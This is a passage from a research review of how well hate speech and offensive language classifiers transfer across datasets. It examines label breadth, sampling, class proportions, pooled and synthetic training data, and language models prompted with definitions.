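Arango and colleagues then reran two published classifiers that had reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on this dataset. Both use recurrent neural networks, which read a text word by word. Badjatiya and colleagues had learned their word vectors from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had copied the hateful tweets to balance the classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues corrected these errors, then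 made sure that no user appeared in both sets, and finally trained on the full dataset and tested on HatEval.

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Errors corrected | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Only users absent from training | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| HatEval | 0.48 | 0.47 |

All the figures are macro-F1, over three classes in the upper two rows and two in the lower two. Neither classifier did better on unfamiliar authors from its own dataset than on HatEval. Most of the loss that researchers would attribute to the new dataset in a cross-dataset test therefore appears as soon as the authors change. The test on unfamiliar authors is harsh, because so few people wrote the hateful tweets that splitting the data by author gives both the training and test sets an unusual mixture.

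Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the training data. They limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added all 1,430 hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset, for a total of 7,006 tweets, about half as many as before. The table shows how classifiers trained on the original or repaired data performed on 9,000 HatEval tweets.

| Measure on HatEval | Badjatiya and colleagues, original | Repaired | Agrawal and Awekar, original | Repaired |
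|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| False positive rate | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Harmful-class F1 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

They credit the improvement to the better distribution of users. But most of the large gain in harmful-class F1 came from flagging far more tweets, both harmful and harmless. Flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.59, which is higher than one of the repaired classifiers and only 0.03 lower than the other.

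Besides changing the mix of users, the repair raised the share of positives from 32% to 42% and widened the harmful class to include hate against any group. All the added Davidson tweets were hateful, so a classifier could learn to flag whatever resembles a Davidson tweet. This shortcut may also explain why the two classifiers scored 0.78 and 0.76 on unfamiliar users from the repaired dataset. The experiment clearly shows that a few users had inflated the original scores, but it is much weaker evidence of how far the cap on tweets per user improves transfer.

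Several of the cross-dataset grids use the Waseem and Hovy dataset as their main or only narrow source. Its poor results could come from its label, its football topic or its handful of authors, and the grids cannot separate these effects.

### One corpus sampled in two ways

Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets that differ in both platform and sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed the platform difference by drawing random and topic-based samples from the same corpus, with the same toxicity label. They did this separately for 312,737 Wikipedia comments and about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. Each sample had 20,000 posts. The topic-based samples contained only posts that mentioned topics likely to provoke abuse, with words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism".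 For Civil Comments, they also drew samples in which every post mentioned Trump.

They trained an SVM on each sample, tested it on held-out posts from the same sample, and averaged the results over three samples of each kind.

| Corpus | Sampling | Share of positives | Recall | Harmful-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia | Many topics | 6.2% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
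| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Civil Comments | Many topics | 9.3% | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Civil Comments | Trump | 13.6% | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Sampling by topic made the harmful posts harder to detect in both corpora, except when the topic was a single name. Under random sampling, the two corpora differ by 0.32, more than twice the largest difference between random and topic sampling within one corpus (0.14). Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method.

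This weakens the claim that focused sampling alone explains the differences between datasets, but the test was mild, because picking posts on a topic out of a large and varied collection does not produce the extreme concentration of authors in the Waseem and Hovy dataset. Razo and Kübler also never tested a classifier outside its own sample, so their results concern how hard the posts are to classify and do not measure transfer. They name training and testing on differently sampled data as future work.

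### The dispute over class proportions

Swamy and colleagues attributed the differences in their grid to the share of harmful posts in the training data, with larger shares giving better transfer. But Wiegand and colleagues found that classifiers trained on two of the datasets with the smallest shares transferred best. The table lists the shares in both studies next to the average macro-F1 on the other datasets.

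| Study | Source dataset | Share of positives | Average macro-F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | Waseem and Hovy dataset | 26% | 0.57 |
| Swamy and colleagues | Founta dataset | 32% | 0.70 |
| Swamy and colleagues | OLID | 33% | 0.76 |
| Swamy and colleagues | Davidson dataset | 77% | 0.76 |
| Wiegand and colleagues | Wikipedia comments from Kaggle | 10% | 0.70 |
| Wiegand and colleagues | Founta dataset | 14% | 0.69 |
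| Wiegand and colleagues | Hate speech collection from 2012 | 14% | 0.55 |
| Wiegand and colleagues | Flames | 32% | 0.66 |
| Wiegand and colleagues | Waseem and Hovy dataset | 35% | 0.58 |
| Wiegand and colleagues | Facebook posts | 58% | 0.63 |

The four datasets of Swamy and colleagues fall in exactly the order they propose. The relationship is reversed in the six datasets of Wiegand and colleagues, with a rank correlation of −0.6, but six datasets are too few to establish a trend.

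Neither study gives strong evidence that the share of harmful posts affects transfer. OLID transferred as well as the Davidson dataset, even though its share of positives was less than half as large. It transferred far better than the Waseem and Hovy dataset, though its share was only seven points higher. The 77% figure for the Davidson dataset is slightly off because it counts only the offensive tweets. Adding the hateful ones, as Swamy and colleagues say they did, gives 83% of the released tweets. In the other study, the 2012 hate speech collection had nearly the same share as the Founta dataset but transferred worst of the six. Wiegand and colleagues attribute the good results to explicit abuse and less biased sampling.

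The share of harmful posts in the Founta dataset differs greatly between the two studies because Swamy and colleagues used 99,996 tweets and Wiegand and colleagues used a version with 59,357. Classifiers trained on the dataset averaged about 0.70 in both studies. The models and target datasets differed, so this is only a hint that the share of harmful posts was not what made the classifiers transfer.

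Swamy and colleagues also cite two datasets in Karan and Šnajder's grid, newspaper comments (63% harmful) and aggressive posts (57% harmful). Classifiers trained on these two had the best scores on other datasets. The newspaper classifier, however, scored almost the same as a rule that flags everything. A high share of harmful examples in training can make a classifier flag more posts, which often raises harmful-class F1.

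The two sides of the dispute that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed were therefore measuring several things at once, and the review found too little consistency across studies to say which dataset properties lead to good transfer.

### Broad labels and the arithmetic of F1

A broad label covers more posts, so it usually has a larger share of positives. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of functional tests for hate speech classifiers, counts only hateful tweets as harmful in the Founta dataset, which makes 5.0% of the 99,996 tweets positive. Counting abusive tweets as well would make 32% of the same tweets positive.

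F1 rises with the share of positives in the test set, so a broad label can look easier to detect than it is. In their study of racial bias, Davidson and colleagues trained a word-based classifier to sort the Davidson dataset's tweets into three classes. Its F1 was 0.92 for offensive tweets (precision 0.96, recall 0.88) and 0.40 for hate speech (precision 0.32, recall 0.53).

If the test tweets had the same class proportions as the full dataset, these figures imply false positive rates of about 0.13 for the offensive class and 0.07 for hate speech. If each class made up half of its test set, the F1 scores would be about 0.88 and 0.66, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.52 to 0.21. Class proportions therefore account for roughly three-fifths of the gap. The rest reflects the lower recall on hate speech, which is a real difference in difficulty. Comparing broad and narrow targets by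 F1 alone mixes differences in difficulty with differences in class proportions.

### Changing one property at a time

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko separated these influences by changing the Wikipedia training data and keeping the test tweets fixed. They first kept all 15,362 toxic comments and varied the number of normal ones. This produced the trade-off between recall and false alarms mentioned earlier but barely changed macro-F1. Adding normal comments lowered recall only slightly for abusive tweets but considerably for hateful, racist and sexist ones.

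The share of positives in the source matters most when the target is narrow, and macro-F1 can hide the effect. This effect also seems too weak to explain the differences in Swamy and colleagues' grid. Raising the share from 10% to 50% changed macro-F1 by 0.003 in this experiment, while the averages in their grid differ by up to 0.19. The comparison is loose, because abusive tweets dominate the test set here and detection of them hardly changes with the share of positives.

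Next, they used equal classes of either 5,000 or 15,000 comments each and repeated each run five times. Average results on the test classes did not change with size. The amount of data may matter more when the harmful class is small. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz found that a classifier trained on a fifth of their English tweets reached 98% of the score it got with all of them, but performance on the hate class kept improving noticeably as they added data. Narrow classes are usually small, so a comparison of labels still has to use the same number of harmful examples for each label.

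The third experiment used a topic model to sort the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics. The researchers judged 11 of these to be specific to Wikipedia, with typical words such as "page", "edit" and "delete". These 11 topics account for 58% of the normal comments, 18% of the toxic ones and only 21% of the normal tweets in the test set. Most of the harmless comments the classifier learns from are therefore about editing Wikipedia.

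When the researchers trained only on comments from these topics, the classifier caught more harmful tweets but also flagged many more normal ones, apparently because it treated anything unlike talk about editing as toxic. They then took the full training set and removed either the normal comments on these topics or all comments on them. The table shows the share of each test class that the classifier flagged.

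| Test class | Full training set | Without normal comments on Wikipedia topics | Without any comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Normal | 4% | 3% | 3% |

Removing only the normal comments on these topics improved all five classes at once. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attribute the gain to topics because changing the share of harmful comments or the size of the dataset had never improved all five. Macro-F1 rose from 0.89 to 0.91 on the tweets and stayed at 0.89 on Wikipedia's own test set. Removing every comment on these topics discards more than half of the dataset. It helped slightly less and lowered recall on racist tweets, but dataset makers can do it before paying anyone to label the comments.

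These gains are small compared with the differences between the test classes. With the best training set, the classifier still caught 96% of abusive tweets and 30% of sexist ones, a gap of 66 points, down from 68. Cleaning up the benign topics therefore barely reduces the advantage on a broad target. Sampling could still be part of the cause, because the researchers only removed comments. The toxic comments still contained few examples of sexism or racism, which a different collection method could have supplied.

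### Groups missing from the training data

Hate speech classifiers can also fail because their training data targets different groups from the posts they are asked to classify. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, built ten collections of posts, each containing hate speech against one group or pair of groups, such as women, Jews, white people, or Muslims and Arabs. To control much of what varies in other comparisons, they drew equal amounts of hate speech from the same four datasets for every collection and kept its share at 30%. The non-hateful posts either mentioned no target or concerned the same group as the hateful ones.

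They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each collection and tested it on all ten. Harmful-class F1 was often over 0.70 when the training and test posts attacked the same group and below 0.40 when they attacked different ones. When 30% of posts are harmful, flagging every post gives an F1 of 0.46, which means many of these classifiers did worse on a new group than they would have by flagging everything.

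Classifiers transferred better between groups of the same demographic kind. Those trained on hate about race or religion did especially badly on hate about gender and sexuality, and less badly on each other's posts. Whether a group is socially dominant or marginalised mattered less. One possible reason is that the most typical words in each collection include references to particular stereotypes or histories, such as "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, "oven" and "gas" for Jews, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people.

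The within-group scores may be slightly too high because Yoder and colleagues duplicated scarce posts up to twice and appear to have done so before splitting the data, a practice Arango and colleagues criticised in Agrawal and Awekar's work. The collections also vary in size, from 1,816 to 27,960 training posts. But neither problem easily explains such a large drop, and platform and class proportions cannot explain it because they were the same throughout. This experiment gives the clearest evidence, among those on narrow labels, that a narrow range of targets limits transfer even when sampling is controlled.

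Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, report much better transfer. They collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, each split evenly across five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sports. They used the same procedure for every topic, limited how many tweets any user could contribute, and had five annotators label each tweet as hate, offensive or normal. They then trained BERT-type models on one topic and tested them on the others. On average, these models scored 96% as high as models trained on the target topic in the English data, and 92% as high in the Turkish data. Gender was the hardest topic to predict from the others in English, and sports was the worst topic to train on for predicting the others in both languages.

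The English result is weaker than it looks, because the score is a weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size, and only 7% of the English tweets are hateful. If a model's F1 on hate fell from 0.5 on its own topic to 0 on another, while its F1 on the other two classes stayed the same, its overall score would fall by less than 5%. That is about the average loss that Toraman and colleagues observed. The Turkish result is better evidence, since 28% of those tweets are hateful.

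The two studies also define the problem differently. Toraman and colleagues label a tweet as hate only if it targets, threatens, incites violence against or calls for physical harm to people because of some trait, and they label less severe insults as offensive. Threats may read much the same whoever they target, while the stereotypes in Yoder and colleagues' data are specific to each group. The topics are search categories that do not identify victims, so a hateful tweet about politics could attack a religious group.

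### Separating the label from the sampling

A controlled test would start with one pool of texts that annotators have labelled both broadly and narrowly. The researcher would train one classifier on each set of labels, with the same number of texts and the same share of positives, and test both on several outside datasets. If the classifier trained on broad labels still transferred better, neither the sampling nor the share of positives could be the cause.

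The choice of benign posts complicates this, because other kinds of abuse count as benign under a narrow label. The Founta dataset is large enough to make three training sets of 14,895 tweets each, with harmful tweets making up one-third of each set.

| Training set | Harmful tweets | Benign tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Broad label | 4,965 drawn from the abusive and hateful tweets together | 9,930 normal |
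| Narrow label, abuse left out | 4,965 hateful | The same 9,930 normal |
| Narrow label, abuse counted as benign | 4,965 hateful | About 6,600 normal and 3,330 abusive |

Comparing the broad set with the narrow set that leaves out abuse would isolate the effect of a broader harmful class. Comparing the two narrow sets would show how much it hurts a classifier to learn that ordinary abuse is benign. Repeating all three with tweets selected by keyword from the same pool would show the effect of focused sampling. The results should include recall and false positive rate for each class, since F1 alone could favor whichever classifier flags more tweets.

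The closest existing comparison is between OLID and AbuseEval, which label the same tweets. The classifier trained on AbuseEval, the narrower label, transferred better to HatEval by macro-F1. But 33% of the 13,240 training tweets are offensive under OLID's label, while 21% are abusive under AbuseEval's. Training on a smaller share of harmful tweets tends to make a classifier flag less, and the OLID classifier's main fault on HatEval was flagging too much. Training each classifier on 2,749 harmful and 8,840 benign tweets would remove this difference, and both datasets contain enough of each.

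Double labels can also come from the original annotation. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how label collection methods affect the models trained on those labels, asked annotators to judge each tweet for both hate speech and offensive language, and told them that some tweets contain both. A researcher could merge the two judgements into a broad label or use the hate speech judgement alone, and the texts and annotators would be the same in both cases.

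## Training on many datasets and using large language models

The experiments so far mostly trained each classifier on one dataset. Developers can now also train one model on many datasets, or give a large language model a written definition and no training examples. Either approach might remove the advantage of broad labels. A model trained on many datasets learns from many kinds of harm, whatever each dataset calls them, and developers can broaden a prompted model's label by rewording the definition.

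### Pooling hate speech datasets

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, combined 83,230 English tweets from 13 datasets and reduced every label to hate or not hate, which turned the broad datasets into narrow ones. They kept the hate speech and the harmless tweets from the Davidson dataset and dropped the offensive ones. They counted only insults aimed at groups as hate in OLID. They list 12,547 OLID tweets as not hateful, but OLID has only about 9,460 inoffensive tweets, so at least 3,000 offensive ones must have gone into the benign class. The pool covers a wide range of targets, but it can't be used to test how a classifier trained on a toxic or offensive label would have performed.

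They trained four BERT-type models on each dataset separately, on the whole pool of 58,213 training tweets, and on a sample of the pool the same size as the best single dataset. Two of the models, BERTweet and TimeLMs, were pretrained on tweets. The table gives the average macro-F1 over 12 test sets.

| Model | Whole pool | Pool cut to one dataset's size | Best single dataset | Which dataset was best |
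|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 0.701 | 0.686 | 0.583 | Measuring Hate Speech (hate against any group) |
| TimeLMs | 0.707 | 0.640 | 0.610 | Waseem's later tweets (racism and sexism) |
| RoBERTa | 0.697 | 0.628 | 0.601 | Waseem's later tweets (racism and sexism) |
| BERT | 0.679 | 0.614 | 0.572 | Hate towards political opponents |

The best single source differed from model to model, and for two of the four models it was a small dataset about racism and sexism. Someone who assumed that the source with the widest range of targets transfers best would have chosen the Measuring Hate Speech corpus for all four.

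The pooled models had an advantage unrelated to breadth. Each test set is the held-out part of a dataset in the pool, so a pooled model has already trained on tweets from the same collection as every test set. A single-source model has that advantage on only one of the 12. The smaller pool also had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, while hateful tweets made up 12% to 33% of each single source.

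For BERTweet, three test sets account for about four-fifths of the gap between the classifier trained on the whole pool and the one trained on the best single source. Two are mainly about sexism, including what remains of the Waseem and Hovy dataset. The third is about prejudice against East Asians during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 746 of its 767 test tweets are hateful. On that set, the Measuring Hate Speech classifier scored 0.13 and the pooled one 0.58, while flagging every tweet would score 0.49. Since 97% of the training tweets on this topic are also hateful, a pooled model can make most of this gain by learning to associate the topic with hate.

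Antypas and Camacho-Collados also collected one test set from outside the pool, using keywords related to International Women's Day and a day against homophobia. Every model did best on these tweets when trained on the small balanced pool, scoring between 0.61 and 0.78. Training on the whole pool gave scores between 0.51 and 0.64, and training on the best single source gave scores between 0.51 and 0.59. Only 20 of the 171 tweets are hateful, so missing one lowers recall on hateful tweets by five points, and a single annotator labelled the whole set. The result is encouraging for pooling, but the test set is too small to settle how well pooled models handle new data.

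### Transfer between languages

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, applied the train-test grid to languages. They trained LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, on hate speech data in each of 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. Models trained and tested on the same language had macro-F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.96. Scores across languages ranged widely. Training on Urdu gave 0.85 on Hindi, as good as training on Hindi, but training on Chinese gave 0.38 on Arabic.

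Similarity in grammar and other structural features was the best predictor of transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.46, followed by overlap in the years of collection (0.35). Difference in dataset size was weakly and negatively correlated with transfer (−0.19). These factors leave much unexplained, since Indonesian data transferred well to Persian (0.79), an unrelated language.

Pooling all 14 languages raised the score in seven and lowered it in the other seven, including by 16 points in Persian and Malay. Training on a cluster of languages that had transferred well to one another never lowered the score and raised it by up to six points. This comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because the researchers had picked them using the same transfer scores.

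The researchers also read examples that a model classified correctly only after training on another language. Openly abusive posts, with slurs or death wishes, transferred even between distant languages, while sarcasm and historical allusions usually did not. The Urdu data, which is full of religious slurs and profanity, was a good training source for Hindi and Bengali. These findings fit the vocabulary explanation for English datasets, but they come from reading selected examples. The study also has no broadly labeled source for comparison, because the researchers kept only the hate label in each dataset and counted offensive and abusive posts as benign.

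*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) uses 16 datasets, with offensive language merged into hate. Its results show how much a pooled model depends on the datasets it is trained on. BERT trained on seven datasets with no Spanish had a macro-F1 of 0.45 on the Spanish test sets. When trained on all 16 datasets, it had 0.77, close to the 0.75 it reached when trained on Spanish alone.

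### One model that keeps every label

Instruction tuning lets developers pool datasets without merging their labels. They turn each training example into a question and an answer, then train a language model to give the answer. The question for a tweet from OLID is whether it is offensive, and the question for a tweet from HatEval is whether it is hateful, so one model can learn both labels.

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 36 English datasets with about 650,000 examples and 61 tasks, and called the result HIPPO. On 14 of 17 test tasks, HIPPO beat versions of Qwen3-4B that were each trained on one dataset. To test it on unseen data, they retrained it once for each test dataset, leaving that dataset out. The table shows macro-F1 on the five tasks with a plain yes-or-no question about harm.

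| Test dataset | Label | No training | Trained without this dataset | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (built on OLID) | Offensive | 0.808 | 0.888 | 0.928 |
| HASOC | Hateful or offensive | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.767 |
| EDOS | Sexist | 0.667 | 0.760 | 0.837 |
| AMI | Misogynous | 0.598 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| HatEval | Hateful towards women or immigrants | 0.581 | 0.525 | 0.568 |

The offensive label had the highest score on unseen data, as in the earlier grids. But the narrow labels did not lose more on average when a dataset was left out of training. Scores fell by 0.040 and 0.064 for the two broad labels and by 0.077, 0.026 and 0.043 for the three narrow ones. This is probably because the pool still held other datasets about sexism when the researchers removed EDOS or AMI, so the model still trained on examples of that label.

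The loss was much larger when the label itself was new. EDOS also labels the kind of sexism in a post, which no other dataset in the pool does. When the researchers left EDOS out, macro-F1 on its two versions of this task fell from 0.71 to 0.43 and from 0.52 to 0.28. For this kind of model, whether a label appeared in training seems to matter more than how broad it is.

Datasets that share a label name do not always transfer well to each other, as HatEval shows. HIPPO did worse on HatEval than the same model with no training, even when HatEval's own training data was in the pool. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that the researchers did not train, scored 0.67. Edman and colleagues give the model only the category's name, without a definition, because many datasets publish none. A model that has learned "hateful" from datasets covering every group will therefore flag attacks on groups that HatEval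 leaves out. The mismatch that Bourgeade and colleagues noticed between HatEval's training and test tweets probably also contributes to the poor results.

### Synthetic training data

Language models can also label training data. Dang and colleagues had four open models label 240,647 web texts as hateful or neutral, and trained another classifier to combine their votes. Adding these texts to the human-labelled data raised the pooled F1 of a language model with one billion parameters from 0.55 to 0.65, but raised that of a model with 14 billion parameters only from 0.761 to 0.767. Over 97% of the web texts were labelled neutral, so the extra data contained few new examples of hate.

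For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead had eight language models write short passages about 34 identity groups, each in the voice of an invented speaker. Six automatic judges labelled the passages, and the researchers drew a training set of 67,452 texts, half hateful and half harmless. They tested classifiers trained on this set against existing ones. Their comparison includes both a broad source and several narrow ones. The table gives F1 for the harmful class.

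| Classifier | Trained to detect | HateXplain | HateBenchSet | Davidson dataset | Measuring Hate Speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (BERT) | Toxic comments | 0.635 | 0.754 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.711 |
| LFTW | Hate written to fool classifiers | 0.724 | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.667 | 0.752 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | Hate, from 13 pooled datasets | 0.717 | 0.827 | 0.908 | 0.688 | 0.785 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Hate in the synthetic texts | 0.713 | 0.889 | 0.788 | 0.709 | 0.775 |
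| Llama-3.1-70B | Nothing specific (prompted) | 0.791 | 0.891 | 0.839 | 0.723 | 0.811 |

The toxicity classifier has the lowest average, even though the test should have suited a broad label. Zhang and colleagues had removed the merely offensive posts from the test sets, so the classifier could not be penalized for flagging them. It scored below all three hate classifiers on HateXplain, HateBenchSet and the Davidson dataset, and above them only on Measuring Hate Speech.

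The comparison still doesn't show that narrow labels transfer better. Detoxify was trained on website comments, while Cardiff-RoBERTa was trained on a pool of tweets like the one Antypas and Camacho-Collados built, which includes three of the four benchmarks. On HateBenchSet, the only benchmark outside that pool, the RoBERTa-based second version of Detoxify came within 0.013 of LFTW. The table does suggest that a toxicity classifier has no automatic advantage on hate speech once its competitors have been trained on varied hate data.

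Zhang and colleagues also varied the range of their synthetic data while keeping its size at 10,000 texts. Training on texts that one language model wrote about five identity groups gave an average F1 of 0.724. Covering all 34 groups raised this to 0.747, while keeping the five groups but using all eight language models raised it to 0.764. Using more models to write the texts therefore helped at least as much as covering more groups. Covering more groups may help a good deal with those that a classifier detects badly. On 12 such groups, a small model averaged an F1 of 0.56 when trained only on texts about the group in question and 0.80 when trained on the full set, though the full set was also more than 30 times larger.

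### Detectors on machine-written text

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced HateBenchSet, a set of 7,838 labelled texts about 34 identity groups, written by six language models. They ran eight widely used detectors on it. A RoBERTa classifier trained on several tweet datasets had the highest macro-F1, at 0.86. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.85 and Perspective API 0.82.

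Perspective API's performance depended heavily on which model had written the text. It scored 0.88 on texts by GPT-3.5 and 0.62 on those by GPT-4, and its accuracy on harmless texts fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the drop to profanity, which appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53% of GPT-4's. They had chosen only detectors whose definition of hate matched their own, so a narrow definition did not prevent these false alarms. They interpret the drop as a sign that detectors perform worse on text from newer models, but the evidence comes from only two models, both now old.

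### Definitions and policies in the prompt

To use a general language model as a classifier, a developer writes a prompt with the task, the post and the permitted answers, and can add a definition of the label. The model then predicts the answer as it would predict any other text. Some safety classifiers work similarly. ShieldGemma, as Chance and Chang describe it, takes a post and a policy in ordinary English and compares the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. It flags the post if the resulting probability of a violation is above 0.5. Other safety classifiers have fixed categories. WildGuard's category for toxic language and hate speech has no definition, so users have to guess how broad it is.

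In principle a moderator can make the label broader or narrower by editing a few sentences in the prompt. The prompts in *Alignment Inertia* (2026) include a very narrow policy and a very broad one. Under the narrow policy, the model should remove only posts that explicitly dehumanise people because of a protected characteristic, and otherwise leave slurs and crude language alone. Under the broad policy, it should remove anything that could seem disrespectful to any person or group, and remove the post when in doubt.

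Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested how closely models follow such changes. They sampled 1,000 posts from each of five datasets, including OLID and the Davidson dataset. Nine language models released between 2023 and 2025 classified the posts with no definition, with the dataset's own definition, and with definitions borrowed from other datasets. The table lists the borrowed definitions from narrow to broad. The bias column shows how much each one changed the share of posts flagged, compared with the dataset's own definition.

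| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Bias in share flagged (points) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | 82.6% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Hate speech (Davidson dataset) | 78.5% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| Toxicity (GameTox, a gaming dataset) | 79.6% | +0.5 | 86.5% |
| Offensive (OLID) | 81.9% | +5.1 | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | 81.1% | +8.8 | 85.0% |
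| Any disruptive behaviour in games | 76.4% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

Changing the definition moved the share of posts the models flagged by 25 points between the two extremes, in the direction the wording implied, but accuracy varied by only about six points. The Fox News definition's 0.6-point lead over the datasets' own definitions is weak evidence that it works better. A borrowed definition cannot be tested as a mismatch on the dataset it came from, so the rows probably cover slightly different posts.

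Prompting also only partly replaced the models' own concept of toxicity. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, and measured how similar its explanation was to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). Definitions, examples and automatic prompt tuning together corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made without them, and 20.8% of the errors made with more than 90% confidence.

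The model's stated confidence doesn't show whether it was given the wrong definition. Confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout and was highest under the narrowest definition. A moderator who prompts the model with an unsuitable policy will therefore see about the same confidence as with a suitable one.

### Current models and the line between offence and hate

The most recent evidence is from *To Jev or Not?*, in which Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna; six decision models, which answer a question by choosing from a fixed list; and CoPE, a small model trained to apply whatever policy the user supplies. All four of their datasets are about hate speech, with somewhat different definitions. HateCheck and a collection the study calls Dynamic consist of texts that people wrote to test classifiers. The other two are HateXplain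 and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

The decision models and CoPE were tested with and without the dataset's definition in the prompt. Adding the definition significantly improved macro-F1 in 8 of 28 comparisons, significantly lowered it in 8, and made no clear difference in 12. It changed up to 28% of a model's answers. On the Dynamic texts, 7% of one small model's answers changed from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. CoPE's answers matched the labels less closely on three of the four datasets when the prompt included the definition. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which assembled definitions from interchangeable parts, had also found that the effect of definitions on zero-shot results was inconsistent across models and datasets.

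A model that applies the written definition strictly can still score lower if the annotators departed from it, as the Davidson annotators seem to have done. Paschalides and colleagues make this point and suggest labelling the same texts under several definitions, with a separate label for each criterion.

The two OpenAI models received the definition every time, so the study cannot isolate its effect on them. They avoided the sharp drop in performance that trained classifiers show on new data. DistilBERT trained on HateXplain had a macro-F1 of 0.46 on Dynamic and 0.33 on HateCheck, while GPT-6 Sol had 0.90 and 0.98. Sol scored lower on posts from real platforms, with 0.78 on HateXplain and 0.68 on Measuring Hate Speech.

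Much of the remaining error on HateXplain comes from offensive posts. When Sol was asked to sort posts into hateful, offensive and normal, it labeled 42% of the offensive ones hateful. Its macro-F1 was 0.60, below the 0.64 of a simple word-counting classifier trained on HateXplain. In the two-class version, where offensive posts count as benign, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Luna behaved much like a classifier with a broad label, although its prompt contained a narrow definition.

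*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) reports similar trouble with HateXplain. Its prompts define each label. GPT-5-chat reached a macro-F1 of about 0.62 on the three classes, while an open model with eight billion parameters reached 0.64 after training on 6% of the data and 0.72 after training on all of it. Adding 16 examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.50 to 0.29. The line between offensive and hateful in this dataset seems easier to learn from many labelled posts than from a definition, perhaps because the annotators drew it inconsistently.

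Splitting the definition into smaller questions might help separate offence from hate. Paschalides and colleagues asked separately whether a post is abusive and whether it targets people for their identity, and counted it as hate only if both answers were yes. One small model had labelled nearly every comment in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus hateful. The separate questions removed 1,255 of its false alarms, and in 96% of these cases the model judged the comment abusive but not an attack on an identity. The method did not help most models, though. Across three of the datasets, it improved macro-F1 significantly in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11, and neither OpenAI model improved.

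### The missing comparison

None of these experiments directly compares broad and narrow labels for current models. Casanova and colleagues varied the breadth of the definition but used models that are now outdated. Paschalides and colleagues used current models but tested only definitions of hate speech. Edman and colleagues trained on both kinds of label but left out one dataset at a time, never all the broad or all the narrow ones together. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) tests an OLID-trained classifier on hate speech in English, French and Arabic, but it starts from a compact trained model of the older kind.

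The comparison would be easy to run, because *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) already includes a prompt for getting both labels for the same tweet from a language model. In the prompt's example, the writer celebrates getting an apartment and calls the reader "bitch", and the expected answer is offensive but not hate speech. Researchers could run such a prompt on posts from several datasets and score each answer against the annotators' broad and narrow labels. This would show whether a current model agrees with annotators more consistently on offence than on hate, and how often it labels a post hate speech when annotators labelled it only offensive.

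## Designing labelling schemes

A labelling scheme limits what later researchers can do with a dataset. They can compare a broad label with a narrow one on the same posts only if the dataset includes both, and most datasets do not. If the annotators did not record a distinction, researchers need new annotation to recover it.

### One post under five schemes

Suppose someone replies to a female sports reporter: "Go back to the kitchen, women don't understand football." The reply contains no swear words or slurs, and it insults one person through a claim about all women. The table shows how annotators following each scheme's written definitions would probably label it.

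| Scheme | Example | Likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single broad label | Perspective API's toxic | Toxic |
| Single narrow label | HatEval's hate towards women or immigrants | Hateful |
| Hierarchy | OLID | Offensive, targeted, then either individual or group |
| Several labels per post | Wikipedia comments with six labels | Toxic, insult and identity hate, but not severe toxic, obscene or threat |
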